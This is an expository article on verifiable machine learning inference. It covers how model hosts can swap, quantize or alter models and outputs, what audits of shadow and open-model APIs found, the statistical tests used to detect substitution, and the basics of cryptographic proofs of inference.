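# Verifiable machine learning inference as a defence against manipulated model outputs

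## What can the host of a model change, and what would it mean to verify its answers?

Verifiable machine learning inference is a family of techniques that let whoever runs a model prove that a given answer came from a given model. Inference means using a trained model to turn an input into an output. The model does this with its weights, which are numbers set during training (a dozen or so in a simple scoring formula, hundreds of billions in a large language model). Most users of large models lack the hardware to run them, so they send their input to a company that has it and get back an answer. The answer doesn't show which weights produced it, so the user would usually have no way to tell if the company had used different weights or changed the answer before sending it.

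The remedy is for the company to publish, before it serves any users, a short string that commits it to one model. With each answer, it then sends a cryptographic proof that this model produces exactly that answer from the user's input. The proof need not reveal the model's weights, which are often the most valuable thing the company owns.

### The parties, and two running cases

Four roles recur. The developer trains or chooses a model. The host runs it and returns its answers. The client sends an input and receives the answer. The auditor tests a model for accuracy, fairness or some other property on behalf of people who cannot test it themselves. It matters a good deal whether one company holds several of these roles.

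A reseller can sell access to a language model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, as Meta has with its Llama models. The reseller rents processors, loads the weights and charges by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its client might be a small software firm that has built a product on the model. In *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on hosted models, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that such a client cannot verify what the reseller actually serves without some extra mechanism.

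A lender might train a credit model on its own loan records, run it on its own servers and keep the weights secret from competitors and from applicants who might game the score. The lender is then both developer and host, the applicant is the client, and a financial regulator may act as auditor.

In both cases the host reads the client's input. *NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for proving the outputs of language models, also assumes that the user trusts the host with the text of the prompt, but does not trust it to run the right model or return the right output. Keeping the input secret from the host is a separate problem that needs different tools. For example, homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on data it cannot read, but does not assure the client that the host ran the right computation.

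### Where a host can intervene

The host can change the input before the model processes it. Long inputs cost more to process, so a host could save money by dropping the earlier turns of a conversation, which Song (2026) lists in *FlashProve-Next* among the forms of cheating that would be profitable. Other edits change the question itself. For example, a lender could run its credit model on a lower income than the applicant declared. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers swapped names and flipped negations, and its attackers include intruders who have compromised the host's servers, so the host may be a victim too.

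Hosts of language models also commonly put their own instructions before the client's text without showing them to the client. A host can cut the cost of each answer by shortening these instructions or allowing the model less hidden reasoning. Hidden instructions can also disguise which model is answering. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a hidden line to tell models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families that they were LLaMA, an assistant built by Meta. Asking the models who they were then identified them much less reliably, although some occasionally contradicted the line. A credit model takes no instructions, and the nearest equivalent is data that the lender adds to the application from its own files.

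The host can also change the weights. Model substitution means answering with a different model, or a cheaper version of it, than the one promised. The host usually does this to save money, and Cai and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with 70 billion weights standing in for one with 405 billion. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes two hosts with other motives. One replaces a safety-trained model with a variant that lacks the safety training, because refusals annoy customers. The other has an audited model trained only on licensed data, but secretly serves a better one whose training data was not all licensed. Clients may well be pleased with the model they get in these cases, so a regulator cannot rely on complaints to reveal the swap. The lender also has a reason to swap models, since it could use one for the regulator's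 tests and another for applicants.

A host can keep the right weights but store them less precisely, which is called quantization. If the published weights take 16 bits each, storing them at 8 bits halves the memory they need and often makes the model run faster. Quantization preserves most of a model's ability and changes its outputs slightly. It is a respectable engineering practice, but a host that promises full precision and quantizes without telling the client is selling less than the client bought. Song's catalogue also includes skipped layers and other forms of pruning.

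A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the host's software uses these probabilities to draw a token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. A host can save money here too, by skipping the check and selling the small model's text. A host could also draw many complete answers and return the one that suits it, such as one that recommends a business partner's product. Every candidate would be a genuine output of the genuine model. Song lists a related attack, in which the host tries one random value after another until it likes the result, among those that *FlashProve-Next* does not claim to stop.

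The host can edit the answer after the model has finished, or skip the model and return a stored answer to a similar question. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives saving compute as the reason for returning stored answers and steering the client's later decisions as a reason for editing answers. The host can also alter the bill. Some models produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer, often with more than ten times as many tokens, and Zhou and colleagues note that customers pay for these tokens but cannot count them.

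Two further interventions matter more to the lender than to the reseller. When the lender turns someone down, it may owe them an explanation, such as a list of the factors that weighed most. Software computes that list separately from the score, and the lender can send a different one. If the model marked an applicant down for their neighbourhood, the lender might tell them that their credit history was too short, which sounds lawful and is hard to contest. The lender can also decline to decide. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain", supposedly because the model had low confidence, and sends them into a review so burdensome that they give up. Regulators then see fewer rejections, and the figures they usually look at show little sign of the discrimination.

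### Fraud and honest faults

Most of these deviations can also happen by accident. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) refers to "malicious, lazy, or buggy" providers, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) grades them more finely. In the mildest case, an honest vendor runs the promised weights on different software, and differences in batching or arithmetic change some of the outputs. Undisclosed quantization is more serious, followed by serving a different model under the promised name. In the most serious case, a host recognises queries that look like tests, routes those to the promised model and sends other traffic to a cheaper one. Such selective routing has no innocent explanation, but serving a different model might. Cai and colleagues mention hosts that reroute requests when the chosen model is overloaded, which still breaks the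 agreement if nobody tells the client.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops and hosts the Claude language models, describes three accidental faults from August and September of that year. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English reply might contain Thai characters. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. Parts of the calculation ran at different precision, which sometimes excluded the most probable token from sampling. When engineers rewrote that code, they exposed a deeper error with a similar effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding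 products in spring 2026: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning from the input, and a hidden instruction to keep replies short, which was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Together, these incidents affected input, hidden instructions, precision and sampling, though no host intended to cheat. Anthropic also stated in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Clients have no way to check that statement, so an honest host cannot use it to distinguish itself from a dishonest one. The company's own evaluations had missed the degradation that users were reporting.

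A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a stated output is the fixed model's output on a stated input, whatever the host's motive. It would have exposed the compiler bug, provided that it covered the rule for drawing tokens, because the software was not following that rule. It would not have detected a problem with the instruction about short replies. Anthropic added that line on purpose, and a host in the same position would have fixed the new text in advance and proved its answers against it.

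There remains the question of how far an output may drift before the host has broken its promise. Zhou and colleagues offer a definition that they call service integrity. Write M\*(x) for the probability distribution over complete outputs that the contracted model gives on input x, and S(x) for the distribution that the service really gives. The service keeps its promise if, for every input x in the client's workload,

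D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

and if the bill equals the published price of the tokens it really used. D is a measure of distance on which the two sides have agreed, and ε leaves room for the harmless differences that come from batching and hardware. The definition is sensible, but it compares distributions, and a client who holds a single answer cannot evaluate a distribution. Testers get round this with large numbers of queries, and audits of commercial hosts have found endpoints that fail. A proof goes another way and makes an exact claim about one answer.

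### Commitments and proofs

The short string that fixes a model is called a commitment. The host computes c = Com(W; r) from the weights W and a random number r, and publishes c. The host can later "open" the commitment by revealing W and r, which lets anyone recompute c and compare it with the published value. The host can also prove statements about the weights without opening the commitment.

The proof involves a claim, called the statement s, and the secret information that makes it true, called the witness w. The host runs a procedure Prove, which turns s and w into a proof π. The client runs Verify, which takes s and π and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The client never handles w. The scheme needs five properties, two of the commitment and three of the proof.

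| Property | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The commitment gives outsiders no usable information about the weights | Com(W; r) ≈ Com(W′; r′) for any W and W′, with r and r′ random |
| Binding | The host cannot find a second set of weights that fits the same commitment | No feasible search finds W ≠ W′ and r, r′ with Com(W; r) = Com(W′; r′) |
| Completeness | An honest host can always prove a true statement | Verify(s, Prove(s, w)) = 1 whenever w makes s true |
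| Soundness | A false statement passes only with negligible probability | If s is false, Pr(Verify(s, π\*) = 1) ≤ δ for any π\* that a cheating host can feasibly compute, with δ negligible |
| Zero knowledge | The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement | Prove(s, w) ≈ Sim(s), where the procedure Sim never receives w |

The sign ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart. In the last row, the procedure Sim produces convincing proofs without the witness. A real host cannot use Sim to cheat, because Sim has a privilege that no real host has, such as choosing in advance the random challenges that the proof must answer. If Sim's proofs look just like real ones, then real proofs cannot be leaking the weights.

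Kang and colleagues use a hash function as their commitment, a public procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Binding then rests on the standard assumption that nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. A plain hash involves no random number, so everyone who hashes the same file gets the same fingerprint. The client wants this for the reseller's published model, but it could expose the lender's secret one. If the credit model is a formula with a handful of rounded coefficients, a competitor could hash one plausible set of coefficients after another until a fingerprint matched, and so learn the formula. Mixing the random number r into the hash prevents this.

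Ordinary soundness is too weak here. A fingerprint has perhaps 256 bits and a model has billions, so practically any commitment fits an enormous number of weight sets, including some that produce whatever output the host likes. Nobody can find those weights, but because they exist, a proof that "there are weights" behind an answer would mean next to nothing. The proof has to show that the host *knows* such weights. Cryptographers call this stronger property knowledge soundness, and define it by requiring that an efficient procedure could in principle extract the witness from any prover that succeeds. Kang and colleagues list it among the properties of their proofs, and Song requires it for the same kind of claim. Together with binding, it ensures that the host must use the same weights for every proof under the same commitment.

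### The basic claim, and why the two cases differ

With these pieces the basic statement takes one sentence. For public commitment c, input x and output y, the host knows weights W that open c and satisfy

y = f(W, x).

The function f is the model's architecture, the public recipe for combining weights and input. (If the commitment uses a random number r, the host must know that too.) Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the same relation as f(x) − y = 0, with input and output public and the weights in the witness. Each of the three public values, c, x and y, guards against one kind of interference. If the host swaps the weights, the new weights will not open c. If it shortens the input, it can only prove a result for the shortened input, which the client will see is not the one they sent. If it edits the answer,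 its proof will be for a different y from the one the client received.

The statement is also narrow. It includes no hidden instructions or random draw, so someone has to add them for a chat service, as Song does by committing to the hidden prompts and the sampling rule along with the weights. It does not cover explanations, and it applies only when the host returns an output. It also does not establish when or on which machine the computation ran. Song states explicitly that the claim is about possessing a valid computation, and argues that a host that reconstructs one afterwards uses at least as many resources as it would running the model honestly. A proof that the credit model returned 540 for an applicant does not show whether 540 is a fair score.

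This narrow statement is useful to the reseller's client because the model's weights are public. Anyone can download them, compute the commitment and compare it with the one the reseller uses. If one competent person does this in public, the client can rely on the result without its own processors. Anyone can also test the model, look for bias and read what others have found. When the proof checks out, the client knows that this model produced the answer, so what people have learned about the model applies to the answer.

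The applicant knows much less, because the lender computed c from weights that nobody else has seen. A valid proof shows only that some fixed model produced the score. The lender still cannot swap in a harsher model for one applicant, or overwrite a score after the fact, as long as every applicant checks against the same commitment. This requires the lender to publish c and leave it unchanged, since a lender that sent c to each applicant privately could send them different values. But a lender that applies the same discriminatory rule to everyone can still prove each of its decisions, and a developer can commit to a model that it built to mislead.

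Establishing more about a secret model requires proving more than inference. Peng and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Verifiable inference concerns a single prediction. Verifiable testing, the minimum a regulator would want, shows that a reported figure such as an accuracy rate comes from the committed model on a declared test set. Verifiable training shows that the weights result from a declared procedure on committed data.

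### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than machine learning services. Anyone who sends work from a weak computer to a stronger one they don't control needs a way to check the result with less computation than the work itself takes. SETI@home, which spread the analysis of radio signals over volunteers' computers, sent each piece of work to at least two machines and compared the results. A client could likewise send the same query to several resellers of one published model and compare their answers. This wouldn't work with the lender, because no second copy of its model exists outside its control.

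Theorists looked for a check that needs only one worker. László Babai and three colleagues showed in 1991 how to check long computations very quickly, and Silvio Micali's "computationally sound proofs" of 1994 let the prover send a single message instead of answering questions. In 2010 Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno named the field verifiable computing and defined it formally. In their definition, the client prepares the function once, sends an encoded input, receives an encoded output, and either decodes the correct result or rejects the output. For years the known constructions required far too much computation to be practical. A group at the University of Texas reported in 2012 that it had reduced the computation needed for one of them, which had been extremely inefficient, by a factor of 10²⁰.

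In this classical setting, the client knows the function and lacks only the power to compute it. This is true of the reseller's client. Early work on neural networks also assumed it, and checked an untrusted cloud's use of a known model without hiding the weights. The lender's applicant does not know the function, so the proof has to be checked against a commitment to the function and must not reveal the function itself.

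In 2022, Kang and colleagues applied these requirements to model serving by proving the outputs of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. Earlier proofs had handled networks for simple datasets of small images, such as handwritten digits. The most accurate version of MobileNet they proved had the right label among its five best guesses for 79% of images. Proving one classification took about 41 minutes on a large cloud machine, and the client could check the 5,952-byte proof in about ten seconds. MobileNet is small enough to run on a phone, so a client who had the weights would do better to run it. For a model this small, the proof is useful only when the weights are secret. Because the proof is a single message, a third party who took no part in the exchange can also check it to settle a dispute.

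The 41 minutes do not include the commitment. When Kang and colleagues added it for the smallest version of the network, hashing the weights inside the proof took about as much work as the inference itself. The host cannot skip this step, because without c the proof establishes only that the host knows *some* weights that turn x into y, and a host can always make up weights to fit an answer.

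## Do hosts substitute models, and can clients detect it by testing?

A client cannot see which weights a host has loaded, but it can send the host many questions and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Most of the public evidence on model substitution comes from such comparisons. They have exposed many endpoints (addresses at which a host serves one particular model) that do not behave like the advertised model, but they reveal much less about why.

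### The audit of shadow APIs

The developers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini keep the weights secret and sell access themselves, but many researchers struggle to pay their prices, and they don't sell in every country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the resellers that have filled this gap and calls their services shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access under its own credentials, bypasses the developer's regional restrictions and does not document where it sends customers' requests.

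To find these services, the team started from papers accepted at two large conferences in 2024. Of these, 2,113 had public code. The code for 92 of them called a language model through an API, and in 21 of those cases it pointed to a shadow service. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services' addresses, collected any new addresses, and repeated the search until it found no more. They ended with 17 services that 187 papers had used, including 116 accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The operators of 15 services gave no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 services had shut down by the time of writing.

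Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer differently, then reports which model in its reference collection gives the closest answers. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers differed unusually widely from the official service's. Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

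Errors in the method are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. If 3% of honest endpoints were wrongly flagged, fewer than one in 24 would be expected to fail.

The individual identifications are less reliable than the total. In two of the 11 cases the closest match was a larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a host would not make that swap to save money. The GPT-5 endpoints at two services matched GLM-4-9B, a model with only nine billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests, but their own trial of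 Qwen2.5-7B suggests that small models fall behind on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B nearly equalled GPT-4o-mini on a science test but scored 3% against 14% on the mathematics. The fingerprint probably detected a real problem with these two endpoints but misidentified the model running on them.

The largest drop in accuracy occurred on three shadow services whose fingerprints LLMmap matched to Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing examination, the official model answered 83.82% correctly, while all three services scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its hidden reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. That is possible, but a second test found no difference between these endpoints and the official one on competition mathematics, where missing reasoning should show most. The three services also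 each agreed with the official answers on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions, which might mean that they all bought from one supplier.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence, but not proof, of which model is running, and they don't infer the operator's intent from it. They also don't extend their results to the 14 services they left untested. But the practical damage doesn't depend on intent. In one set of attempts to make Gemini-2.5-flash produce harmful text, the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the shadow services about 0.67, so a safety study that relied on the shadow services would have made the model look safer than it is. Price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost.

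### Hosts of open models

When the developer has published the weights, a tester can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the host's. Even with random sampling turned off, so that the model always picks its most probable token, an honest host's text can differ from the tester's. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services in this mode, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A tester therefore has to check whether the answers differ by more than hardware and software would explain.

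Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method. Let P be the distribution of the reference model's answers and Q the distribution of the host's. The tester assumes that P = Q, draws answers from both, and rejects the assumption if the two samples differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an honest endpoint, which the tester usually fixes in advance at 5% or 1%. Its power is the probability of flagging an endpoint for which P and Q differ.

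Long answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so counting identical answers gets nowhere with a small sample. Gao and colleagues instead measure the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token (up to a scaling factor). With y and y′ drawn from the reference model and z and z′ from the host, they estimate

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

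where E stands for an average and MMD for maximum mean discrepancy. If both sources have the same distribution, answers agree across the two samples as often as within each, and the result is zero apart from noise. To see how much noise to expect, the tester computes the same quantity many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference model. The endpoint fails if its value exceeds, say, 95% of those.

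In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, including quantized ones. Complete replacements were easier to detect, and the test caught all of them except some swaps between Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the full-precision model and the common 16-bit version. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints tested at Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, and states that the company knew nothing of the work before publication. The most expensive audit cost less than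 a dollar.

A host can fail this test without substituting the model. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than they should have been, and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, would have that effect even with the right weights. Gao and colleagues requested a particular temperature, but a host can ignore the request.

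In a later audit, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test can flag a model for a trivial reason. It flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

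Zhu and colleagues could confirm this cause from outside because the missing space was visible in the text. When the text shows no such sign, confirming a cause usually takes information from inside the host. Anthropic provided such information about its 2025 faults, tracing weeks of worse answers to misrouted requests and software errors. An outside tester could have mistaken those faults for the use of a cheaper model.

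### Three newer tests

Model equality testing needs several answers to each prompt, and a host may notice a customer who keeps asking the same thing. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that sends each prompt to the host only once. The tester also runs the prompt 100 times on a local copy of the model. For each answer, the tester looks up how highly the local model ranked every token among all possible next tokens, and averages the logarithms of these ranks into a score. Then the tester finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

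r = (number of local answers with a lower score) / 100,

with a random rule for ties. An honest host's answer is just one more draw from the same pool, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere. Over 100 prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard test checks if they do.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of this test over substitution rates from 0% to 100%. For models quantized to 4 bits, the average was 0.64 for Llama, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, somewhat better than the MMD test in each case. For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, it was 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test did no better than flagging endpoints at random.

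Both tests compare the host with a single reference setup, and honest hosts differ in their setups. They choose their own temperature, add a default instruction or apply a penalty that discourages repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from a company called TokenRhythm, start from the observation that such choices shift all of a host's answers together, while a host that swaps models for some requests leaves a few answers that stand out. They score each answer by how much it would surprise the promised model at temperature T:

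z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise at that position under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. For genuine answers at the right temperature, z should be close to 0 and rarely above 3. The tester picks the temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero, which removes the shared shift, and then counts the answers still above 3. The endpoint fails if it has more of these than the tester would expect from any of 16 to 19 honest setups.

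Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then simulated hosts that answered one request in ten with a cheaper or older model. With 200 requests, the test's power to detect the main substitute was 33% for short answers and 69% for long ones when the promised model was a Qwen model, and 89% and 100% when it was a Gemma model. The two older tests had no power on short answers once they were recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest setups. Mei and colleagues built the rival method themselves and had to adapt the older tests for this comparison, though they also ran the MMD test on Qwen in a form closer to its original design and got the same result.

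Even so, API-TAIL almost never caught one substitution, in which the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the current one on long answers. The test's power stayed at or below 7%, even when a quarter of the answers were substituted.

These error rates also depend on which setups the tester counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition penalties from their list of honest setups, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. The list also includes weights stored at 4 bits, and endpoints that served Qwen in such a format passed nearly every audit. A client who had paid for full precision would consider those passes missed substitutions.

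All of this scoring requires the promised model's weights. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only access to an official service, so their test also works for secret models. They ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have habits here, and favour some numbers over others when told to choose at random. The tester puts five such questions to the host 50 times each and compares how often each option comes up with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. A chi-squared test on each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services were the same. The tester then combines the five p-values as

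T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)].

The tangent grows very large when pⱼ is close to zero, so one such question is enough to raise an alarm even if the other four give no evidence of substitution.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible complete substitutions among 16 current models. The average p-value was below 0.005 for every pair. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, and the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. That accuracy is an average over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so the false-alarm rate could still be almost 8%, above the 5% target.

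The test is also very sensitive to instructions that the host adds. A hidden line asking for lower-case answers made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits, even though the model was unchanged. Some clients would want to know about such a line, but the test cannot distinguish an added instruction from a different model. Miao and colleagues tested partial substitution only in simulations based on stored answers. These simulations estimated the substituted share well, but they assumed that the host picks the requests to divert at random.

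### How a substitution can escape

Quantization is difficult to detect because it changes the text so little. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model to tell the original from 8-bit copies. Across four models and four types of classifier, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmarks are little better at detecting quantization. The original 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.17% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

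A host can also make substitution harder to detect by using the substitute for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit Llama model with genuine ones, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit model. Against smaller models quantized in the same way, its power was below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but their median also covered harsher changes such as 4-bit weights.

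Even a fairly accurate test produces many false accusations if most hosts are honest. In the trials that Zhang and colleagues ran on their own endpoints, the MMD test flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints substituted models, a test with those error rates would flag about 81 of them and 42 of the 900 honest ones, so about a third of the accusations would be wrong. Repeating the test on a flagged endpoint reduces chance errors, but not errors caused by a missing space or an unusual temperature, which recur in every test.

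All these calculations assume that the host treats the tester like any other customer. That assumption fails if the host recognises test queries and routes them selectively. Well-known benchmark questions are easy to recognise, and so are five questions that arrive 50 times each. Ordinary-looking prompts sent once are harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues designed their test with this in mind, but they have not tried it against a host that knows the method. An audit's results hold only for the queries the auditor sent, at the time they were sent.

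### Average behaviour and single answers

An audit can still be well worth a few cents to a client choosing between resellers. It estimates how far the delivered output distribution is from the promised one, averaged over the test prompts. If the distance is large even after the tester has ruled out formatting and temperature, the client has good reason to ask the host for an explanation or switch to another. A pass means that any difference on those prompts was probably too small or too rare for the test to detect.

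Testing is much less useful to a client who wants to rely on one particular answer. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a given answer could have come from the promised model or from a cheaper one. Mei and colleagues describe partial substitution as "invisible in any single response". Their method marks individual answers as unusual, but the promised model sometimes produces unusual answers too, and a substitute mostly produces ordinary ones. Sending more queries gives a better estimate of how often the host substitutes, but doesn't show which answers came from a substitute.

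An audit can also miss rare deviations because its sample may not include any. If a host diverts a share ρ of its requests at random, the probability that an audit of N requests includes none of them is (1 − ρ)ᴺ. Anthropic's misrouting fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, one in five audits of 200 requests would contain no affected answers, so even a perfect detector would miss the fault. The probabilities behind each token, or other additional information from the host, would make the tests more sensitive, but the host has to agree to provide it.

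The lender's applicant cannot use any of these methods. They all need either the model's weights or a second service that the tester trusts to run the same model, and only the lender has a copy of its credit model. An applicant who could submit hundreds of invented applications might learn how the scores usually behave, but would still not know whether the lender had used the same model to score their real application.

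## How does a cryptographic proof of inference work?

A proof about one answer has to cover the calculation that produced it, and most of that calculation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Checking a matrix product is much easier than computing it, as the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s with a short random test.

Suppose one layer of a network has weights W and receives the input X (each inner bracket is a row):

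W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], X = [[1, 4], [2, 5]].

The host returns Z = [[4, 13], [6, 15]] and claims Z = WX. The client draws a random list of numbers r, say (1, 5), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, Zr = (4 + 65, 6 + 75) = (69, 81). On the right, the client first computes Xr = (21, 27) and then W(Xr) = (42 + 27, 81) = (69, 81), so the two sides agree. If the host had changed the 13 to a 14, Zr would have been (74, 81), and the client would have caught the forgery.

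The client checks the product of two matrices without multiplying them together. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the full product.

The client can miss a forgery if it draws an unlucky r. Let D be the difference between the host's matrix Z and the true product. The client misses the forgery only if Dr = 0. If Z is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry. Whatever the other numbers in r are, exactly one value of the number that multiplies this entry makes that row of Dr zero. So if the client draws each number in r at random from a field of size p (a number system with p elements), it misses a forgery with probability at most 1/p. In the example, it misses the forgery only if the second number in r is 0.

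The host must not learn r before it sends Z. If the host knew that r would be (1, 5), it could return (−1, 14) as the first row, because −1 + 5 × 14 is also 69.

Freivalds' test requires the client to hold W and receive every layer's intermediate results, but the lender's applicant will never hold W. A proof of inference keeps the random test but has the host do most of the work. The host converts the model to integers, commits to its weights and writes the network as a set of equations. For each answer, the host records every intermediate value and proves that these values satisfy the equations.

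### From decimals to integers

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. In 16-bit half precision, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that the order can change with the software and with the number of requests a server handles together, and that one changed token alters every later one.

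Proof systems avoid this by using integers in a finite field, which consists of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Every sum or product is replaced by its remainder on division by p, so p − 1 acts as −1. Arithmetic in the field is exact, and every nonzero number has an inverse, which is why the argument above had exactly one unlucky value.

To convert a weight, the host multiplies it by a fixed scale and rounds the result. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) use a scale of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in *zkLLM*, so a weight of 0.73 becomes 47,841. To their knowledge, zkLLM was the first proof system designed specifically for large language models. It can prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

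When the model multiplies two scaled numbers, the result carries the scale twice, so the host has to divide by the scale γ and round again. The field has no rounding operation. Instead, the host supplies the rounded quotient Z′ and a remainder R, and proves that

Z = γZ′ + R, with −γ/2 ≤ R < γ/2.

With γ = 8, for example, 45 becomes 6 because 45 = 8 × 6 − 3. Without the limits on R, the host could claim any quotient and choose R to fit.

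Wrapping round can also let a host cheat, because an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary integers. Solberg's system, Sable, uses p = 2,130,706,433, just under 2³¹. One of its steps multiplies small numbers by a power of two to bring them into the range from 16,384 to 65,535. The number 130,050 is already above that range, but 130,050 × 2¹⁴ = p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 in the field and so falls within the range. A cheating host could have used this to normalise a row of numbers by the wrong factor. Solberg therefore limits the size of the number being multiplied, and adds similar limits throughout the system, to keep both sides of every equation below p.

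The choice of field also affects precision. Numbers below 2³¹ fit into a single machine word, which makes Sable's arithmetic fast, but the model has to work with small integers. Weights and the inputs to matrix products range from −127 to 127, and a sum of 32,768 products of two such integers can reach almost 2²⁹. The field in zkLLM has about 2²⁵⁴ elements. That leaves plenty of room for 16-bit scales, but each operation takes a processor several steps.

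### Constraints and the execution trace

The host next writes the integer model as arithmetic constraints, which are equations in additions and multiplications that the intermediate values must satisfy. The rescaling equation is one of them. A constraint does not prescribe how the host finds a value, as long as only the right value fits. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a layer at a steady size, needs a square root, and a field has no convenient way to take one and round it. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, lets the host supply the whole-number root s of a number q and prove that

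s² ≤ q < (s + 1)².

For q = 50, only s = 7 passes, because 49 ≤ 50 < 64.

When a client sends an input, the host runs the integer model and records the execution trace, which lists every value the model computes to produce its output. The host commits to the trace as well as the weights, so it cannot change a value after it learns the client's random choices. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values for a text of 16,384 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights.

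The host can produce one proof for a whole reply instead of a separate proof for each token. The model's prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so once the reply is complete, the host can run the prompt and reply through the model in one pass and prove that pass.

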